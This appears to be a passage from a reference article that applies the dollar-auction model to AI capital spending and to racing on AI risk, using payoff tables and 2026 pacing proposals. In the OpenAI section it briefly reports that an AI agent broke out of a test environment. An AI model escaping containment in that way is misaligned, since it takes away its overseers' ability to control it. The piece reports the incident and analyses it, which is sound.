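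How much companies can recover depends on how soon they try. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's recent investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which it expects to last seven to forty years. A server depreciated over six years keeps half its book value after three, but its actual value may be lower. According to *AI Capex Arms Race*, Amazon shortened the expected life of some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was moving quickly.

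Reuse also works best when only one company needs it. If demand for AI collapsed, many owners would be looking for tenants at the same time, and rents would fall just when they needed the money. Something similar happened to the companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. In 2001 only 5 per cent of the installed capacity was in use. The cables took about a decade to fill up, and dozens of companies went bankrupt in the meantime.

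Some of the largest sums in the AI race have not been spent yet. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. The unspent cash isn't a sunk cost, and the promised purchases are sunk only to the extent that the company can't cancel them, renegotiate them or sell the computing to someone else.

### A dollar with a consolation prize

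A small change to the auction shows why the loser's share and recoverable spending matter so much. The calculation is original to this reference and uses illustrative numbers. Suppose the winner gets $1, the loser gets 40 cents, and both bidders recover half of what they spend.

Ann and Ben can each count on at least 40 cents, so they are competing only for the extra 60 cents that goes to the winner. At full dissipation, when the contest uses up everything they are competing for, their combined net cost averages 60 cents. Since they get half their money back, they spend $1.20 on average. The two prizes total $1.40, so together they keep an average of 80 cents after the net cost.

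| | Loser gets nothing, no recovery | Loser gets 40 cents, no recovery | Loser gets 40 cents, half recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount fought over | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Expected gross spending | $1.00 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Expected net cost | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Bidders keep between them | nothing | $0.80 | $0.80 |

Gross spending above the value of the prize doesn't prove that anyone is trapped. The two bidders spend a total of $1.20 in a contest for a dollar, yet each comes out 40 cents ahead on average. If they could recover three-quarters of their spending, they would spend $2.40, more than both prizes combined, and together would still come out 80 cents ahead.

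Recoverable spending also makes a follower more willing to raise. A raise of 10 cents now costs Ann only 5 cents net, and winning leaves her 60 cents better off than losing. She breaks even if Ben has about an 8 per cent chance of quitting, compared with 10 per cent under Shubik's rules.

The example gives the loser 40 cents however little he spends, but a laboratory that stopped improving its models would probably lose many of its customers. More than 60 cents would then depend on winning, and the bidders could expect to keep less.

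### Trap, bet or bubble

The same spending could come from an ordinary bet on a growing market. A company making such a bet invests only as long as it expects the next data centre to earn more than it costs. It ignores what it has already spent, and it might invest even if it had no rivals.

In a bubble, investors overestimate what an asset is worth or how soon it will pay. Bernstein and Cummings think this is happening with AI. Cummings expects trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but not soon enough to justify the investments. The two economists predict that investors will lose patience. The fibre boom fits this pattern well. Its promoters said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year.

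A dollar auction works differently from a bubble, although Genestoux's title links the two. Investors in a bubble are wrong about what the prize is worth, so they stop buying when they learn its real value. Ann and Ben know they are bidding for a dollar, yet they keep bidding above that amount.

Buntz offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on mistakes or sunk costs. In his table of outcomes, a company that holds back while its rivals invest falls behind, and one that invests while they hold back gains an advantage. If companies value the outcomes as he suggests, investing is the better choice whatever the others do, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma rather than a dollar auction. Buntz adds that a chief executive who overspends along with everyone else can at least say he followed the consensus. Managers may therefore spend more than is good for their shareholders.

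A company investing more after lowering its own estimate of the returns would be much better evidence of a dollar auction. The evidence would be stronger still if the company's records showed that it did so because a rival had raised its spending, or because it didn't want to write off what it had already spent. The extra investment would have to be a new commitment, because a company that keeps paying after bad news may only be meeting its earlier ones. Alphabet, for example, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026.

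No public evidence of this kind has appeared. The closest is a Goldman Sachs estimate that 许 reports in the Chinese-language article *AI交易裂缝扩大*. The bank estimated that the return on invested capital at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had fallen from 40 per cent to 25 per cent, the lowest since its data began in 2016. The companies still kept raising their investment. But the estimate doesn't show what they expect to earn from their next investment. It is an outsider's measure of the return on all their past investments, and unfinished data centres lower it because they cost money before they earn any.

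Their public statements are about the future too. In 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that AI might be a bubble, but Meta kept investing heavily. Either man could favor investing regardless of past spending if he thought missing a huge market would be worse than wasting some money. Executives also have reason to sound confident in public, so their private estimates of the returns may be lower.

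There are some signs that companies can stop bidding. In October 2026 Oracle said that it expected its capital spending to fall in its 2029 financial year, and it limited additional financing before its 2030 financial year to $20 billion, as 罗 (2026) reports in the Chinese-language article *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期*. Investors welcomed the news, and Oracle's shares rose by as much as 13 per cent. Oracle may yet change its plans, and announcing a cut a few years ahead is much easier than making it. But a company that felt unable to stop would be unlikely to announce when it meant to. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction in its 2026 forecast is not such a sign, because it was made only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

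## Does competition over AI risk follow the pattern?

Competition over risk starts much like a dollar auction, because each developer can gain by taking slightly more risk than its rival. The resemblance weakens later, because a developer can back out of a risk it hasn't yet taken, while a bidder can't withdraw a bid.

### The exchange of August 2019

An early version of the risk argument appears in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Participants were debating whether AI is like nuclear weapons, and one of them described a race between two parties with three outcomes. In A, someone builds the technology wrongly and does large, permanent harm. In B, the rival succeeds, and in C, we succeed. We prefer C to B and B to A.

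The participant argued that if going a little faster adds only a little more risk, "a dollar auction like dynamic" can follow. Each side accepts a bit more risk to finish first, and without coordination both end up going as fast as they can.

Suppose that Ann and Ben now run rival laboratories, and that A is worth 0, B 50 and C 100. Ben is about to finish first with a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If Ann lets him, she can expect 0.95 × 50, or 47.5. If she can overtake him by accepting a 6 per cent risk, she can expect 0.94 × 100, or 94. So she overtakes him, and then Ben has the same reason to accept 7 per cent.

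| Ben's risk | Ann lets him finish | Ann overtakes him at one point more | Ann withdraws and Ben slows to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 94 | 49.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 49 | 49.5 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 98% | 1 | 1 | 49.5 |

In Shubik's auction, a successful raise always leaves the follower 90 cents better off than stopping would. In the competition over AI risk, the benefit of overtaking shrinks as the risk grows, because the winner is less likely to get anything. The benefit disappears only when Ben reaches 98 per cent, and by then disaster is almost certain whoever finishes first.

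Another participant doubted that sensible rivals would go so far. Suppose we have reached a risk of 99 per cent and the rival, slightly ahead, is at 98. If we committed to not building the technology, the rival could finish it at a risk of about 1 per cent. With the values above, withdrawing is worth 0.99 × 50, or 49.5, whereas continuing is worth 0.01 × 100, or 1, even if we finish first.

All of that gain comes from Ben slowing down. If he carries on at 98 per cent after Ann has gone, withdrawing is worth 1 to her, no more than continuing. He has good reason to slow down once he has nobody to beat, but he must be sure that she has stopped. The participant assumed common knowledge, meaning that both sides know the facts and each knows that the other knows them. A third laboratory would also remove Ben's reason to slow down, since he would still have someone to beat.

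The reply also assumes that B is better than A. The first participant had noted that a cynical enough party might prefer disaster to a rival's success, and such a party would never withdraw. Even if Ann is less cynical than that, her choice depends heavily on how much she minds losing. If she values Ben's success at 50, withdrawing beats a certain win only when her own risk is above 50.5 per cent. If she values it at 90, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent, and if she values it at 10, it rises to about 90 per cent. The reply therefore rules out a race to 99 per cent, but not a race to some very dangerous levels.

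### Who backs down?

The first participant accepted that withdrawing could work, since a party to this race, unlike a bidder in a dollar auction, can de-escalate. But the contest then becomes something like a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down and the worst outcome is that neither does. Ann wants Ben to be the one who withdraws, because then she gets C instead of B.

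Suppose that if both laboratories press on, each runs a 90 per cent risk and has an even chance of finishing first. If only one gives way, it cuts its risk to 1 per cent and lets its determined rival go ahead, and the rival then slows down, which cuts its own risk to 1 per cent too. If both give way, they proceed carefully and each still has an even chance of finishing first.

| | Ben gives way | Ben presses on |
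|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives way** | Ann 74, Ben 74 | Ann 49.5, Ben 99 |
| **Ann presses on** | Ann 99, Ben 49.5 | Ann 7.5, Ben 7.5 |

In two equilibria, either Ann or Ben presses on and the other gives way, much like the auction equilibria in which one person bids and the other stays out. Ann and Ben prefer different ones. In a third equilibrium, each presses on with a probability of about 37 per cent, so both press on about one time in seven.

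At lower risks the game changes again, this time to a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk when both press on is 30 per cent, each can expect 52.5 from doing so, more than the 49.5 from giving way to a determined rival. Pressing on is then the better choice whatever the other does, although both would get about 74 if both slowed down. With these values, the game changes at a risk of 34 per cent, so clear-headed rivals may find it harder to hold back when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme.

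### An unusual kind of bid

Risk isn't a sunk cost in the way that a bid is. Ann owes her 95 cents as soon as she bids them, but a laboratory that plans to skip a safety test creates no risk until it runs the system, and it can change its mind before then. It can't always undo what it has already done, though, such as when outsiders have copied a model it wants to recall.

Only people who choose to bid can lose money in a dollar auction, but an AI disaster could harm anyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. A laboratory that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than people outside the race would.

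In the dollar auction, the auctioneer hands over the dollar however high the bidding goes, but an AI disaster could leave nobody with a prize. The losses could also exceed what the competitors staked. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from standard investment theory, which predicts that people facing extreme uncertainty will wait. It then models the race between the United States and China as a preemption game, in which each player may move early for fear that the other will move first. The loss from failure in this model goes beyond the money invested, because the race itself creates a risk to everyone's existence.

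Bidders in a dollar auction announce their bids, but no one can directly observe a laboratory's risk of disaster, and the laboratory itself may not know it to within a factor of ten. This makes the 2019 solution much harder to use, because Ann can't check whether Ben has slowed down enough to cut his risk from 98 per cent to 1 per cent, and he can't easily prove it to her.

### Models made for the race

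Economists have built models of the AI race that don't borrow the auction's rules. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" if it gets there. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and both the pace and the risk go up.

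In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

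Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if all goes well, but there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 300. If Ann builds it, her expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. If someone else builds it, she faces the same danger with no chance of the prize, and her expected payoff is −90. She would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it herself than let someone else do so.

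This looks like bidding more than a dollar for a dollar, but sunk costs play no part in it. So firms chasing a prize of negative value would not by itself be evidence of a dollar auction. The model also doesn't show that today's laboratories have crossed the threshold, since that depends on how likely and how bad they think a disaster would be.

The model offers a remedy that the auction lacks. A firm that can credibly commit to spending more on safety gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, whereas in the auction, Ann's promise to bid less encourages Ben to bid. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but that their effect on risk reverses at the critical size. With few firms, more resources can let each one spend more on safety, so limiting computing power does not always help.

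### Does racing serve the racer?

These models assume that finishing first is better than letting a rival finish first. Grace (2026) questions this in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She points out that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward racing, just as chess champions could play fiercely at an event that gave prizes only for checkers. She imagines cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and other cities' desire for one doesn't prove that it is worth having.

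Grace is right that we can infer little about the competitors' interests from their speed. Her Trojan horse analogy is less convincing if an AI disaster would reach everyone. A cautious city can protect itself by leaving its horse outside, but a careful laboratory would still be exposed to the disaster, so Dziuda's reason for taking part still applies. Grace's argument is stronger where the harm would fall mainly on the developer or its country.

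Other critics of racing argue that its supporters exaggerate the reward, because the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the rest. They also argue that the race adds to the danger, since it leaves less time for safety research and could destabilise nuclear deterrence. If the winner would gain a decisive advantage, its rivals would have reason to sabotage or attack the project before it finished, which further complicates the military case for racing.

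These points lower the value of C, and some raise the risk of A. They make withdrawal more attractive, but they don't settle what a developer should do if it expects a rival to ignore them.

### Attempts at an agreement

O'Neill excluded collusion and threats from his version of the auction. Companies and states can use both, which is perhaps the largest difference between them and his bidders. In autumn 2026, several of these companies and states publicly discussed limits.

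In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. This addresses Ann's inability to see Ben's risk. He left limits on the pace of progress to future coordination, and warned that some kinds would be legally difficult without government support.

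In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not pass a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

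The essay didn't commit anyone to stopping at any particular point. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI did say that in September, after an AI agent broke out of a test environment, it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". That pause is better evidence than the essay's principles that a leading laboratory can hold back, at least after an alarming incident.

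Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but he didn't commit Anthropic to a limit. His main objection was that the measure misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the reply, gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

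Kaplan also warned that laboratories could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker, and that a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He suggested also tracking a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that developers could game the measure, but still think a limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down.

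Comparing laboratories is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Each piece is then easier to predict, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to a limit than it is. Developers could correct for this, but only if they agreed on how.

Meanwhile, the models were improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. The figures come from tests on OpenAI's own code and measure ability, not danger, but they suggest that an agreement would have to take effect quickly to make much difference.

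*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause, partly because Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but proposes legislation to slow the most capable developers. Anthropic has also taken some steps voluntarily. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

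Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, which he considers optimistic, and six such waits would add only 12 weeks. His criticism is fair as a judgement of safety, but even a small delay counts against the idea that a developer can't lower its bid. Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a lot when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

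Mowshowitz (2026) raises a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy its example, which works best if Anthropic is near the front, but staying there also encourages them to race. A single delay can't show which effect is larger, and a rival might use the six weeks to catch up instead of slowing down.

### Washington and Beijing

In the 2019 thread, one participant said governments were "staying a mile away from AGI", while another expected them to push hard once the technology came close. Governments were involved by September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

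They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

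The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported the most specific result the next day. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Even if both governments keep to it, it restricts only how their armed forces use AI, not how fast their developers build it.
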